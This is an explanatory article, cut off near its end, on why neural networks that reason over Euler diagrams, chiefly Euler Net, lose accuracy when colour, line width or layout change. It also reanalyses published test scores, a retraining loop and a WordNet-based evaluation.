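# Why neural networks that reason over diagrams fail when the diagrams look different, and how this is tested

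## What it means for a reasoning network to depend on how its input looks

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large number of values, called weights. Some neural networks draw logical conclusions from pictures. Euler Net, for example, reads syllogisms (arguments from two premises to a conclusion) from coloured circles that stand for sets. Others solve matrix puzzles like those in IQ tests, or judge whether two shapes are the same or different. Several of these networks answer almost every question correctly when the pictures resemble their training pictures. Their accuracy can fall a long way when the colours, line widths, shapes or layouts differ, even where a person would say that nothing relevant had changed.

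The drop in accuracy is odd because the validity of an inference doesn't depend on how it looks. "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" holds whatever the letters stand for and however they are drawn. If a network gets this inference right only when the diagram is drawn with thin lines, it has learned something narrower than the logic, or something else altogether.

### How a network learns from examples

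Training uses inputs paired with their correct answers. The network computes an answer from an input, a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the correct one, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps repeat many thousands of times. The algorithm works only from these pairs and has no access to the rule that connects pictures to answers.

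A network with enough weights can memorise its training pairs, so a good score on them proves little. The textbook Deep Learning with Python points out that such a network can even fit pairs with randomly shuffled answers. Researchers therefore divide their pairs into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the network, for instance with more or fewer layers, and to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end. They need this third set because every choice based on validation scores leaks a little information about the validation pairs into the network, and after many such choices the validation score is too high.

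European law uses the same division. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines training, validation and testing data, and requires testing data to provide an independent evaluation of the system. The definition does not require test inputs to differ in kind from training inputs, and in ordinary practice they don't, because all three sets come from shuffling and splitting one large collection. The split guards against memorising, but not against reliance on a feature that all the pictures in the collection share.

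### Visual form and logical content

Draw a small circle, A, inside a larger circle, B. In an Euler diagram each circle stands for a set, and the drawing says that all A are B. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, match each of the four kinds of statement in a syllogism to a relation between two circles:

- "all A are B": circle A is part of circle B;
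- "some A are B": the circles share some area, whether they partly overlap or one contains the other;
- "no A are B": the circles share no area;
- "some A are not B": circle A is not part of circle B.

Line width is not in this list, so the same two circles drawn with a thick pen still mean that all A are B. The two drawings have the same logical content (the relations and rules that determine the correct answer) but differ in visual form (how an input looks).

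A picture x is drawn from a content c and a style s, so that x = draw(c, s), while the correct answer y = g(c) depends only on the content. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) built matrix puzzles with planned differences between training and test. Their program first picks abstract relations, then values such as sizes and shades, and draws the pixels last.

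Which features count as style depends on the task. If colour tells the reader which circle is A and which is B, it acts as a name. Swapping the two colours then turns "all A are B" into "all B are A", and the answer should change. Replacing both colours with two new ones is harmless only if the reader can still tell from the picture or the instructions which circle is which. Line width also stops being a matter of style when the line is thick enough to fill the gap between the circles, because this destroys the information the drawing was meant to carry.

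### Why the training pictures can leave the rule open

Circle A lies inside circle B when the distance between their centres plus A's radius is no more than B's radius, so a network that judges containment needs some way to estimate radius. It could, for example, trace the outline or count coloured pixels. An outline of radius r and width w covers about 2πrw pixels. If every circle in the training pictures has a line exactly 2 pixels wide, a radius of 20 pixels gives a count of about 251 and a radius of 40 gives about 503, so the pixel count is a good guide to size.

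At width 4 the ink doubles, and a network that counts pixels will take every circle for one twice as large. At width 1 it will take every circle for one half as large. Here is what happens to two drawings, both with radii of 20 and 40 pixels:

| Distance between centres | Is A inside B? | Ink count, width 2 (training) | Ink count, width 4 | Ink count, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | yes | yes | yes | no |
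| 30 pixels | no | no | yes | no |

The tracing network and the counting network give the same answers on every training picture, so their losses are equal and training doesn't favor either one. Validation and test pictures from the same source also have lines 2 pixels wide, so using ten times as many would not reveal a difference. Telling the networks apart requires testing them on pictures with a different line width.

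Even then, the test has to include drawings that expose the network's mistake. With thick lines (width 4), the counting network classifies overlap as containment. It still gets the first drawing right, and it would score perfectly on a thick-line test made up entirely of circles inside circles. At width 1, it classifies containment as overlap.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, all equally valid. Which network training produces can depend on seemingly unimportant choices, such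 as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

They separate this from a different problem, in which the misleading cue does improve the training score. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks carried the doctors' judgement, some of which may not have been visible in the skin, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. Computer-made diagrams usually avoid this problem. The program works out the correct answer from the circles, so a network that uses the intended rule can also get a perfect score on the training diagrams.

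The ink count is a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers in training but is not the intended rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with pictures of stars and moons. In their training pictures, the stars are larger than the moons and always appear in the top right or bottom left corner, while the moons appear in the other two corners. The pictures can be sorted correctly by shape, size or position. People intend shape to be the rule, but nothing in the pictures indicates this.

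A wrong answer on a changed picture can have several causes. In the ink example, the network misreads the radius, but its rule for comparing distances and radii is sound. Another network might read both circles accurately but apply a bad rule, such as "A is inside B whenever A is smaller", which works on training pictures that never show a small circle outside a large one. The test itself may also be at fault, because the new drawing is illegible or its answer key is wrong. All of these lower the score, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

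### Accuracy, gap and chance level

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new inputs that come from the same process as the training inputs. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on inputs from a different process. The generalisation gap is the first minus the second, so a network with 98% accuracy on familiar pictures and 60% on changed ones has a gap of 38 percentage points. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines out-of-distribution performance more formally, as performance on data from any distribution other than the training one, and adds that the usual training objective does not determine it, because the loss covers only data from the training distribution.

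"Out-of-distribution" can refer to any distribution other than the training one, from slightly paler lines to white noise, so the label means little unless the change is specified. The boundary is also partly a convention. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) count unfamiliar objects as in-distribution if they are of the same type as the training objects, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. For example, they count a new handwritten letter as in-distribution if the network was trained on other handwritten letters.

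Accuracy also needs to be compared with chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach. Chance level is 50% for two equally common answers and 12.5% for the eight candidate answers in the puzzles of Barrett and colleagues. The accuracy to beat is higher when the answers are not equally common. Deep Learning with Python gives the example of a two-answer task in which 90% of the examples share one answer, so always giving that answer scores 90%.

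The same accuracy gap can therefore mean different things depending on the task. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a fall from 98% to 50% leaves the network no better than guessing. With eight equally likely choices, guessing yields 12.5%, so 50% is still about 43% of the way from chance to a perfect score. A gap of zero doesn't show robustness if both accuracies are at chance level.

### Appearance change and rule change

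Tests can differ from the training pictures in two ways that require different abilities. An appearance change, such as replacing thin circles with thick ones, alters how the diagram looks but not how to find the correct answer. A rule change introduces relations, or combinations of relations, that were absent from training. Suppose a network has trained on pairs of premises such as "all A are B" with "all B are C", and "no A are B" with "all C are B", but never on "all A are B" with "no B are C". Testing it on that last pair is a rule change, even if the circles look exactly as they did in training.

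The standard term "covariate shift" covers both a change in appearance and the unseen pair of premises. It means that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to any given input does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a network that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them, which is close to an appearance change. The unseen pair of premises also fits the definition, because its correct answer is the same whether or not the pair was in the training set.

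Some tests mix the two. Barrett and colleagues describe a possible test in which a network trains on puzzles where sizes or quantities increase, then faces puzzles where the intensity of a colour increases. This is a rule change by the definition above, because the relation "increases" is familiar but has not been combined with colour before. Yet the network might fail because of a reading problem, since it never needed to tell shades apart in training.

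Mixing can also happen by accident. Suppose someone tests the effect of size by drawing larger circles at random positions on the same canvas. Larger circles overlap more often, so fewer pictures will represent "no A are B". A network that was already weaker on overlapping circles will then score lower, even if size itself doesn't affect its accuracy.

One way to avoid this problem is to change one thing at a time and compare answers picture by picture. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation, as opposed to a shifted evaluation, which only compares average scores. In the circle example, this would mean drawing each pair twice with the same centres and radii, once with thin lines and once with thick ones, so that any change in the answer would be due to line width.

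### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and pretraining

When several rules fit the training pictures equally well, the network's design and starting weights help determine which one it learns.

A convolutional network applies the same learned filters to small windows, often 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the image, as the *Image classification* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* explains. Later layers combine local patterns such as edges into larger ones. Reusing the filters helps the network recognize a circle when it moves to another part of the image, but not when its line gets thicker.

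A vision transformer, presented by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It relates every patch to every other through an operation called self-attention. The design includes very little built-in information about two-dimensional space, so the network has to learn from data where the patches are relative to each other.

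Pretraining fits a network's weights on a large, general dataset, and fine-tuning then adjusts them by training on the task of interest. Tartaglini and colleagues use two common kinds of pretraining: training on ImageNet, a large set of images with category labels, and CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions. The pretraining data may well have included thick lines, so a picture can be out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning set without containing anything new to the network.

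## Euler Net: syllogisms read from coloured circles

Euler Net is a convolutional network that takes two pictures of coloured circles as premises and outputs what follows from them. It makes very few mistakes on pictures like those in its training set. In January 2026 researchers retrained it on a simpler inference. When they then changed the colour, thickness and fill of the circles, its accuracy fell from 100% to between 46% and 75%.

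### Syllogisms and their diagrams

A syllogism has three terms. In "all Greeks are humans, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal", "humans" is the middle term, which connects the premises by appearing in both and is absent from the conclusion. Each premise and the conclusion take one of four forms: "all", "some", "no" or "some not".

A syllogism has three statements, each with four possible forms, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Each premise can also mention its two terms in either order, which brings the total to 256. Dong and colleagues list 24 of these as valid, meaning that the conclusion is true whenever both premises are. Some of the 24 draw a weaker conclusion than the premises allow, such as "some Greeks are mortal" in the example above. That conclusion follows only if at least one Greek exists. The Euler diagrams used here meet this condition because every circle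 stands for a set with at least one member.

A drawing of two circles is more specific than most statements in a syllogism. "Some X are Y" fits three different drawings, and so does "some X are not Y". Euler Net works with the drawings, so it handles the relations "inside", "contains", "partly overlaps" and "apart". Its designers left out equality because two coloured outlines of the same size and position would hide each other.

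### From two pictures to four numbers

Wang, Jamnik and Liò presented Euler Net in 2018 in *Investigating diagrammatic reasoning with deep neural networks*. They named the sets by colour so that the network does not have to read letters and match them to circles. For the premises "all blue are green" and "all green are red", the first picture shows a blue circle inside a green one, and the second shows a green circle inside a red one. Green is the middle term because it appears in both pictures. The green circle can differ in size between the pictures, since only the relation within each picture matters.

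Each picture goes through an encoder, a convolutional network that turns it into a list of numbers. Wang (2020), in *Neural Diagrammatic Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the encoder seven convolutional layers. The two encoders are twins: they have the same weights, so Euler Net processes both pictures in the same way. A second part, the reasoning network, takes both lists and computes four numbers between 0 and 1. Each number is the estimated probability that one particular relation between blue and red is compatible with the premises:

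1. red is inside blue;
2. blue is inside red;
3. blue and red partly overlap;
4. blue and red are apart.

In the example, blue must be inside red, so the correct answer is [0100]. In a later paper, Dong and colleagues write the answer to the same problem as [1,0,0,0], which differs only in the order of the positions.

Other premises allow more than one relation. Suppose blue partly overlaps green, and green is inside red. Part of blue is in green and therefore in red, so blue and red can't be apart. Part of green is outside blue but inside red, so red can't be inside blue. Blue may be inside red or partly overlap it, so the correct answer is [0110].

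The training answers come from a table that Wang and colleagues built by hand. With four relations in each picture there are 16 combinations, and set logic fixes the entry for each. The entries below give the possible relations of blue to red:

| | Green inside red | Green contains red | Green overlaps red | Green apart from red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue inside green** | inside | any of the four | inside, overlaps, apart | apart |
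| **Blue contains green** | inside, contains, overlaps | contains | contains, overlaps | contains, overlaps, apart |
| **Blue overlaps green** | inside, overlaps | contains, overlaps, apart | any of the four | contains, overlaps, apart |
| **Blue apart from green** | inside, overlaps, apart | apart | inside, overlaps, apart | any of the four |

Only four of the 16 combinations determine how the blue and red circles are related. Three others, marked "any of the four", leave all four relations possible.

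Several entries in the answer can be 1 at once, so the four outputs don't have to add up to 1, and the loss treats each entry as a separate yes-or-no question. The usual penalty for an output p is −log p if the correct entry is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. For the answer [0100], outputs of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total loss of about 0.42. If the second output were 0.5, the loss would be about 1.01, and training would push that output up.

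To make a problem, a program picks two relations at random, draws circles of random size and position that satisfy them, and looks up the answer in the table. Wang and colleagues generated 96,000 problems and split them 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. Euler Net solved 99.5% of the test problems, and 99.4% in a harder version with three circles per picture. All its errors in the two-circle version were on problems with more than one possible conclusion.

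### Which network reached 99.8%

The 99.8% score that later publications often credit to Euler Net belongs to MXGNet, a different network that Wang, Jamnik and Lio (2020) presented in *Abstract Diagrammatic Reasoning with Multiplex Graph Networks*. They designed MXGNet mainly for matrix puzzles but also tried it on the syllogism pictures. For these they kept Euler Net's encoders and added a module that compares positions in one encoded picture with positions in the other. MXGNet scored 99.8% with both two and three circles per picture, and the same paper repeats the original Euler Net's scores of 99.5% and 99.4%.

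Later accounts seem to confuse the two networks. The Lamarr Institute's *Structure helps when data is powerless*, a post by Tiansi Dong, cites the 2018 and 2020 papers together for "a neural network" with 99.8% accuracy on 8,000 new tasks. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, by Dong and colleagues, gives 99.8% on 8,000 test items as Euler Net's result. The correct figure for Euler Net is 99.5%, though the difference of 0.3 percentage points matters little in practice. The test size doesn't match the 2018 paper either, which used a tenth of 96,000 items, or 9,600.

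Euler Net is also confused with the similarly named system in *Learning Syllogism with Euler Neural-Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2020). That system takes premises in symbolic form, not as pictures. It represents each term as a ball with a centre and a radius, adjusts the balls until they stand in the relations that the premises require, and then reads the conclusion off the finished arrangement. Colour and line width can't affect the result because the input has neither. The more recent Sphere Neural Networks work on the same principle.

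### What a score of 99.5% required

Wang's thesis tests what each part of Euler Net contributes. Replacing the reasoning network with a single linear layer, which can only add up weighted inputs, cut accuracy to 62.0%. Shortening the encoders from seven layers to three cut it to 87.0%. When Wang removed the encoders and gave the reasoning network symbolic codes for the relations instead of pictures, accuracy was 99.9%. This suggests that Euler Net made most of its few mistakes on familiar pictures by misreading them.

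Wang reduced the reasoning part to one hidden layer of four units and forced unimportant weights to zero. With 53 effective weights left, the system still solved 98.8% of the problems. This is less surprising given that a network that can sort each picture into one of four classes needs only the 16-entry table to solve every problem.

Wang acknowledges that Euler Net may have learned only such a table. For two premises the table is the complete rule, so memorising it isn't a shortcut in the reasoning step. But the high score doesn't show that Euler Net could draw inferences outside the table. The program picks both relations at random, so all 16 combinations appear thousands of times in the 96,000 problems, and the test contains no new ones. Wang proposes longer chains of premises as a better test, because a network would then have to use one conclusion as a premise for the next.

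The thesis also includes an early test of how appearance affects accuracy. Wang added random noise to the pictures and bent them with a wave of up to 8 pixels, and accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. This is good evidence that small irregularities do little harm. However, the circles kept their usual colours, and the test did not systematically vary the line width or the fill. Wang describes Euler Net's out-of-distribution performance in general as poor.

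### The grape test

Dong, Liò and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, tested those other features on a new task, taken from an experiment in which monkeys saw a grape go into one of two jars, A or B, without seeing which. If the experimenter then showed that A was empty, a clever monkey chose B. The grape is in A or B, and it isn't in A, so it is in B. Logicians call this inference a disjunctive syllogism.

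They began with an Euler Net that had reached 100.00% on the classic syllogisms and trained it further on pictures of this task. In the first picture, two circles stand for the jars, and both are striped to show that either might hold the grape. The second picture is the same except that one circle, chosen at random, is empty. The correct output is [1100] if the grape is on the left and [0011] if it is on the right. Every training picture used the same colours, thickness and arrangement, and only the circles' location on the canvas varied.

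The researchers made 96,000 problems and used 88,000 for training and 8,000 for validation and testing. Accuracy on matching pictures was 100%. They then tried three variants:

- **Random colour:** accuracy was 75.00%.
- **Random colour and random thickness:** accuracy was 53.57%.
- **A clear circle and a full circle in the second picture:** accuracy was 46.43%. The first picture stayed as it was.

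The network now scored 6.25% on the classic syllogisms it had learned before. Dong and colleagues conclude that Euler Net can handle only the patterns in its training pictures, and argue for Sphere Neural Networks instead.

The 100% score is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. The first picture always shows two striped circles, so it doesn't help distinguish one problem from another. A network can ignore it and answer every question by finding the striped circle in the second picture, without combining the two premises.

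This also limits what the failures can show about logic. A network that only has to decide between left and right has little room to learn a bad rule, so it seems more likely that it fails to recognise stripes or emptiness in an unfamiliar colour. The filters in the first layer of a convolutional network respond to particular mixtures of red, green and blue, and training on fixed colours did not require them to work for others. This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by changing the colour and checking whether the encoder's output still differs between striped and empty circles. If it does, the problem must lie later in the network.

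### What each variant really changes

In the classic task, colour identifies the sets, so it is part of the logical content. In the grape task, left and right identify the jars, so colour carries no information and changing it affects only appearance.

This may have made the grape task harder for Euler Net than for a network trained from scratch. Euler Net's weights came from a task in which colour was essential, and the new training pictures all used the same colours, so the new training did not penalise it for relying on colour. Comparing it with a freshly trained network would show whether the earlier training mattered.

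The second variant changes thickness and colour together, and none of the variants changes thickness alone. The effect of thickness can only be estimated from the difference between 75.00% and 53.57%, assuming the effects of the two changes add up.

The clear/full variant is the hardest to interpret. In training, stripes meant "the grape may be here" and an empty circle meant "the grape is not here". A full circle is a new symbol, and its natural meaning is "the grape is here". The second picture then shows the conclusion directly, whereas the original only ruled out one jar. A person would probably find this version easier, but a network that had learned to pick the striped circle would find no stripes in the second picture. The variant keeps the correct answer but may change how to find it, so it doesn't test appearance alone. A failure could mean that nobody had taught the network the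 new symbol.

### Is 53.57% the same as guessing?

The grape task has two equally common answers, so chance level is 50%, and 53.57% and 46.43% are close to it. But the network has four outputs, and the paper doesn't state how they were scored as right or wrong. If all four had to match after rounding, an output such as [1000] would count as wrong even though it is closer to [1100] than to [0011], and guessing each place at random would succeed only one time in 16, or 6.25%. A network trained on just two answers will probably produce one of them most of the time, so 50% is the more sensible comparison, but the scoring rule should be published.

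The size of the test set matters more, but the paper doesn't clearly give it for the three variants. It describes the test set as the same as in the earlier experiment, which can't be literally true because the pictures are different. This might mean that the size was the same, up to 8,000. But the percentages suggest a much smaller test. Rounded to two decimals, 21, 15 and 13 out of 28 give the reported 75.00%, 53.57% and 46.43%, and no smaller test could produce all three.

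The published figures fit a test of 8,000 items badly. The closest counts of correct answers are 4,286 and 3,714, or 53.575% and 46.425%, and they match the published figures only if the first is rounded down and the second up. This makes a test of 8,000 items look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that there were 28, because software can round this way and multiples of 28 would also fit.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, for both sizes:

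| Variant | Accuracy | Interval with 28 items | Interval with 8,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour | 75.00% | 57% to 87% | 74% to 76% |
| Random colour and thickness | 53.57% | 36% to 70% | 52% to 55% |
| Clear and full circles | 46.43% | 30% to 64% | 45% to 48% |

Even with 28 items, the fall from 100% is real, because a network that almost never errs on matching pictures would not make seven mistakes in 28 by chance. The order of the three variants is much less certain. Euler Net gets only six more items right with random colour than with random colour and thickness, and if the two variants were equally hard, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. So a small test would support the claim that changing the look of the circles hurts Euler Net, but would provide little evidence on whether thickness does any damage beyond that of colour.

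If the test was small, the two lowest scores could also come from a network that always gave the same answer. If the program picks the empty circle at random in 28 problems, a split of 15 to 13 between left and right is common. A network that always answered "left" would then score 53.57% or 46.43%, depending on which side had more. Publishing the answers for each picture would show whether this happened. Dong and colleagues offer their code and data on request.

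### Why 6.25% on the old task is forgetting

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Euler Net uses one set of weights for everything it does. During the grape training, the loss measured only errors on grape pictures, so the algorithm could overwrite weights that the classic syllogisms depended on without increasing the loss.

An appearance failure happens when the weights stay the same and the pictures change. In this case the weights changed, and the network lost its ability to solve the kind of classic pictures it had mastered before the grape training. A copy saved before that training would still solve them, so the difference in appearance between the classic and grape pictures can't explain the loss by itself.

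The output codes probably made things worse. The grape task reuses the four places of the classic task with new meanings. In the classic task, [1100] would mean that blue may contain red or be inside it, but can't partly overlap it or be apart from it. No pair of premises in the table leads to that answer or to [0011]. If the retrained network gave only these two grape answers, and all four places had to match, it would score zero on the classic problems.

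The actual score, 6.25%, is one in 16. A network would get this score if it still solved one of the 16 combinations, assuming all are equally common in the test, or if it filled all four places by coin flip. Either way, the network had lost almost all of its old skill. A standard remedy is to mix classic problems into the grape training, because mistakes on them would raise the loss.

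## Retraining Euler Net on its own errors

Training on more varied pictures is an obvious remedy for a network that fails on unfamiliar ones. Dong and colleagues tried this with Euler Net in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*. A well-trained Euler Net scored only 56.0% on circles with random sizes and positions, but reached 97.8% after repeated retraining on problems it had got wrong. The improved network then scored 76% on a test built from a database of English words. The detailed figures suggest that the way the test was scored caused this lower result, rather than another failure to generalise.

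### What changed in the pictures

The original program, by Wang and colleagues, first picks the logical relations and then fits circles to them, so all 16 combinations are about equally common.

The new program first picks the circles' centres and radii at random, but every circle must lie fully inside the image and have a radius of at least 0.1. The relation between the circles follows from these choices, so how often each relation occurs depends on the radii. If the image is 1 unit wide, two randomly placed circles of radius 0.1 are apart about 84% of the time, compared with only 2.5% for two circles of radius 0.25.

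A different mix of relations alone can lower the average score, but not by this much. The original Euler Net got 0.5% of its test problems wrong, and each combination made up about a sixteenth of that test. Even if all the errors fell in one combination, its error rate would be about 16 × 0.5% = 8%, so Euler Net would still score about 92% on a test made up entirely of that combination.

Most of the fall must therefore come from something new in the pictures themselves, such as unusual sizes or distances. Euler Net needs both pictures to find the answer, so misreading one picture in four would roughly account for the fall (0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56).

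The 56.0% is harder to interpret because the experiment also allows pictures with a single circle, for which the correct output is [0000]. The original training set had none of these, so a plain Euler Net would fail on them because it was never trained to give that answer. The paper doesn't report how many of them the random test contained, if any.

The scoring may also have been stricter than in 2018. The new system counts an output as correct if its loss is below a threshold, but the paper doesn't give the threshold. If the threshold is low, an output of 0.6 where the correct entry is 1 could count as an error, even though it rounds to 1.

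### How the loop works

Dong and colleagues call the extended system Super Euler Net. Each round has five steps:

1. The program draws two random pictures.
2. It works out the relation in each from the centres and radii, and computes the correct answer.
3. Euler Net processes the pictures, and the program calculates the loss.
4. If the loss is above the threshold, the program saves the pictures with their correct answer.
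5. Once it has saved enough problems or run out of time, it mixes them with nine times as many from the original training set and retrains the network.

Suppose the first picture has a blue circle of radius 0.12 and a green one of radius 0.25, with centres 0.10 apart. Blue is inside green, because 0.10 + 0.12 is less than 0.25. In the second picture, the green circle has radius 0.15, the red one has radius 0.20, and their centres are 0.30 apart. They partly overlap, because 0.30 lies between the difference of the radii (0.05) and their sum (0.35). Blue may then be inside red, partly overlap it or be apart from it, so the correct answer is [0111]. If Euler Net treated green as inside red in the second picture, it would output something close to [0100]. The loss would be high, and the program would save the problem.

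Mixing in old problems guards against the catastrophic forgetting that Dong and colleagues found after the grape training. The paper on the loop gives no score on the original test set after retraining, so it is unclear how well this worked.

The retraining loop depends on a program that can already solve every problem. Such a program is easy to write for circles with known coordinates, but for photographs or hand-drawn diagrams, people would have to supply the answers.

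### What the 97.8% measures

Dong and colleagues retrained Euler Net on its own errors for 20 rounds. Accuracy on random circles rose unevenly and peaked at 97.8% after the 19th round. They attribute the ups and downs to the random search for errors. Forgetting may also contribute, because the published procedure starts each search with an empty collection of errors. If a round leaves out errors saved in earlier rounds, the network can lose some of what it learned from them.

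The share of wrong answers fell from 44.0% to 2.2%, a reduction of 95%. However, random circles were out-of-distribution for Euler Net only before the loop. By the end, the network had trained on problems from the same generator, so new random circles were close to an in-distribution test.

The 97.8% is also the best of 20 results. Choosing a round by its test score uses the test set as a validation set, which makes the score slightly too high. The size of this effect depends on the number of test problems, which the paper doesn't give.

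Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove, because the answer key uses exact coordinates while the network receives only pixels. In an image 100 pixels wide, two randomly placed circles of radius 10 pixels come within half a pixel of touching about 1.4% of the time, and a slight overlap then looks almost the same as a slight gap. The retraining loop saves only errors, so as the network improves, these unclear drawings are likely to make up a growing share of the new training data.

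Errors also become harder to find as accuracy rises. At 56.0% accuracy, the program must draw about 2.3 problems to find one error, but at 97.8% it must draw about 45. A fixed time limit could therefore leave later rounds with far fewer new errors to train on.

### Syllogisms from WordNet

WordNet is a database of English that links word meanings to more general ones, such as "elementary particle" to "natural object". Dong and colleagues used these links to write premises with known conclusions. For example, all elementary particles are natural objects and no artifacts are natural objects, so no elementary particles are artifacts. They also included the negation of each conclusion, here "some elementary particles are artifacts", which the network should reject.

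The test covers the 24 valid types of syllogism. Some of these differ only in wording, since "no X are Y" means the same as "no Y are X". Merging them leaves 14 groups. Each group has 500 pairs of premises, and each pair has two conclusions, for a total of 14,000 tasks.

The network from the 19th round scored 76% overall. It reached 100% on 8 of the 24 types and between 50% and 83.3% on the other 16.

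Unfamiliar words can't be the reason, because Euler Net receives no words. Dong and colleagues used the original Euler Net's tool to turn the premises into coloured circles and the conclusions into four-place codes. Unfamiliar drawings are probably not the reason either, since Euler Net was already nearly perfect on pictures from its original source.

### Why a perfect Euler Net would get the same score

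Euler Net's output lists every relation between blue and red that the two drawings allow. The WordNet test checks one particular conclusion, whose code can differ from the output's even when both are correct.

In the syllogism "all X are Y, all Y are Z, so some X are Z", let X be the blue circle and Z the red one. The drawings put X inside Z, so the correct output is [0100]. But "some X are Z" is true whether X is inside Z, contains it or partly overlaps it, so its code is [1110]. Compared place by place, the two codes agree in two of four places, which gives a score of 50%. The negation, "no X are Z", has the opposite code, [0001]. A false conclusion should differ from the output in every place, but this one differs in only two, so it also scores 50%.

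The reported accuracy for this type is exactly 50%. The table applies the same calculation to one example from each level of accuracy, assuming that Euler Net makes no mistakes. "Some" and "some not" each fit three drawings, so types with such a premise have three results, which the calculation averages:

| Example | Places that agree, out of 4 | Calculated accuracy | Reported accuracy | Types at this level |
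|---|---|---|---|---|
| All X are Y, all Y are Z, so all X are Z | 4 | 100% | 100% | 8 |
| Some X are Y, no Y are Z, so some X are not Z | 2, 4 and 4 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 4 |
| Some X are Y, all Y are Z, so some X are Z | 2, 4 and 3 | 75% | 75% | 5 |
| Some X are not Y, all Z are Y, so some X are not Z | 2, 4 and 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1 |
| All X are Y, all Y are Z, so some X are Z | 2 | 50% | 50% | 6 |

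The calculation reproduces the reported accuracy of all 24 types. Its average over the 14 groups is 76.8%, close to the reported 76%. The paper doesn't state its scoring rule, so the rule used here is an inference, but 24 matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The matches also imply that the network made almost no mistakes.

A post from the Lamarr Institute supports this explanation. It reports that Wang's supervised network also scored 76% on the same 14,000 tasks, and it doesn't mention a retraining loop. If the score depends on the codes, retraining can't raise it, so the two networks should get the same result.

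The 97.8% and 76% scores don't conflict, because the first comes from comparing the output with the full list of possible relations and the second from comparing it with the code for a single conclusion. The evidence here suggests that the low score comes from the test, rather than from the reading or the rule.

The mismatch would disappear if the scoring rule accepted any conclusion that is true under every relation the output marks as possible. In the example above, X is inside Z, which makes "some X are Z" true and "no X are Z" false. Under this rule, a perfect Euler Net would score 100% on all 24 types. Dong and colleagues could check this with the outputs they already have. They instead take the 76% as a sign that more data and training may never bring the network close to symbolic reasoning.

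### How far the repair reaches

The retraining loop could mean that wider training data fixes most of Euler Net's failure, or that each fix works only on the kind of picture the new generator produces. The WordNet result doesn't show which is right, because a perfect network would get the same score with or without the loop.

The first reading has good support for size and position. The same kind of network learned to handle most random circles once its training included them, so its design was not the main obstacle. It probably failed mainly because the original pictures covered too narrow a range of sizes and positions.

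In their next experiment, Dong and colleagues changed the green circle, which stands for the middle term, to other colours in both pictures. The further the new colour was from green, the less accurate a well-trained Euler Net became, with accuracy falling as low as 8.1%. That is worse than always giving the most frequent answer, which would score 18.75% if all 16 combinations were equally common.

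But some colours far from green are close to red or blue, which could make the sets hard for anyone to tell apart. The lowest scores are convincing only if the three colours stayed distinct.

Dong and colleagues conclude that Euler Net may not have learned the geometric relations between circles at all, but the result has another possible explanation. The network could find the middle circle by its green colour and then compare positions and sizes correctly. A new colour would then disrupt only the first step.

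The description of the retraining loop mentions random centres and radii, but not random colours. Training without random colours wouldn't penalise a network for relying on green, so the retrained version would probably fail on new colours as well, though the paper doesn't report that test. If it did fail, adding random colours to the generator might fix the problem, as adding random sizes did, but this wouldn't address line width, fill or any other feature that the generator kept constant.

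### What a better control would need

The most useful addition would be a second diagram generator that is not used in the retraining loop. It could choose sizes and positions by different rules while keeping the colours and the mix of relations the same. The researchers would use validation problems to choose the best round of retraining, then test the network from that round once on diagrams from the second generator. A high score would show that the improvement extends beyond the kind of diagrams used in retraining. Separate tests could then change only the colour or only the line width.

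The experiment also needs comparison networks. One would train for the same number of extra steps on only the original problems, to show how much of the gain comes from longer training. Another would train on random new problems, not just those the network got wrong. If this second network also reached about 98%, the improvement would come mostly from the wider range of pictures rather than the search for errors.

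The remaining 2.2% error rate should be investigated with larger networks and sharper images. If the errors cluster among circles that almost touch and disappear at a higher resolution, they come from misreading the image. If they persist among clearly drawn circles, a larger network might still remove them. The whole procedure should also be run several times with different random seeds, because we can't tell from a single uneven curve whether another run would peak at 95% or 99%.

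## Can more training data ever be enough? The argument from syllogisms

Retraining raised Euler Net's accuracy on random circles from 56.0% to 97.8%. But in the June 2026 paper that describes the retraining loop, Dong and colleagues argue that no amount of data can bring a trained network to what they call symbolic-level reasoning. Dong (2025) had already made this case against supervised learning in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*, a talk at Cambridge.

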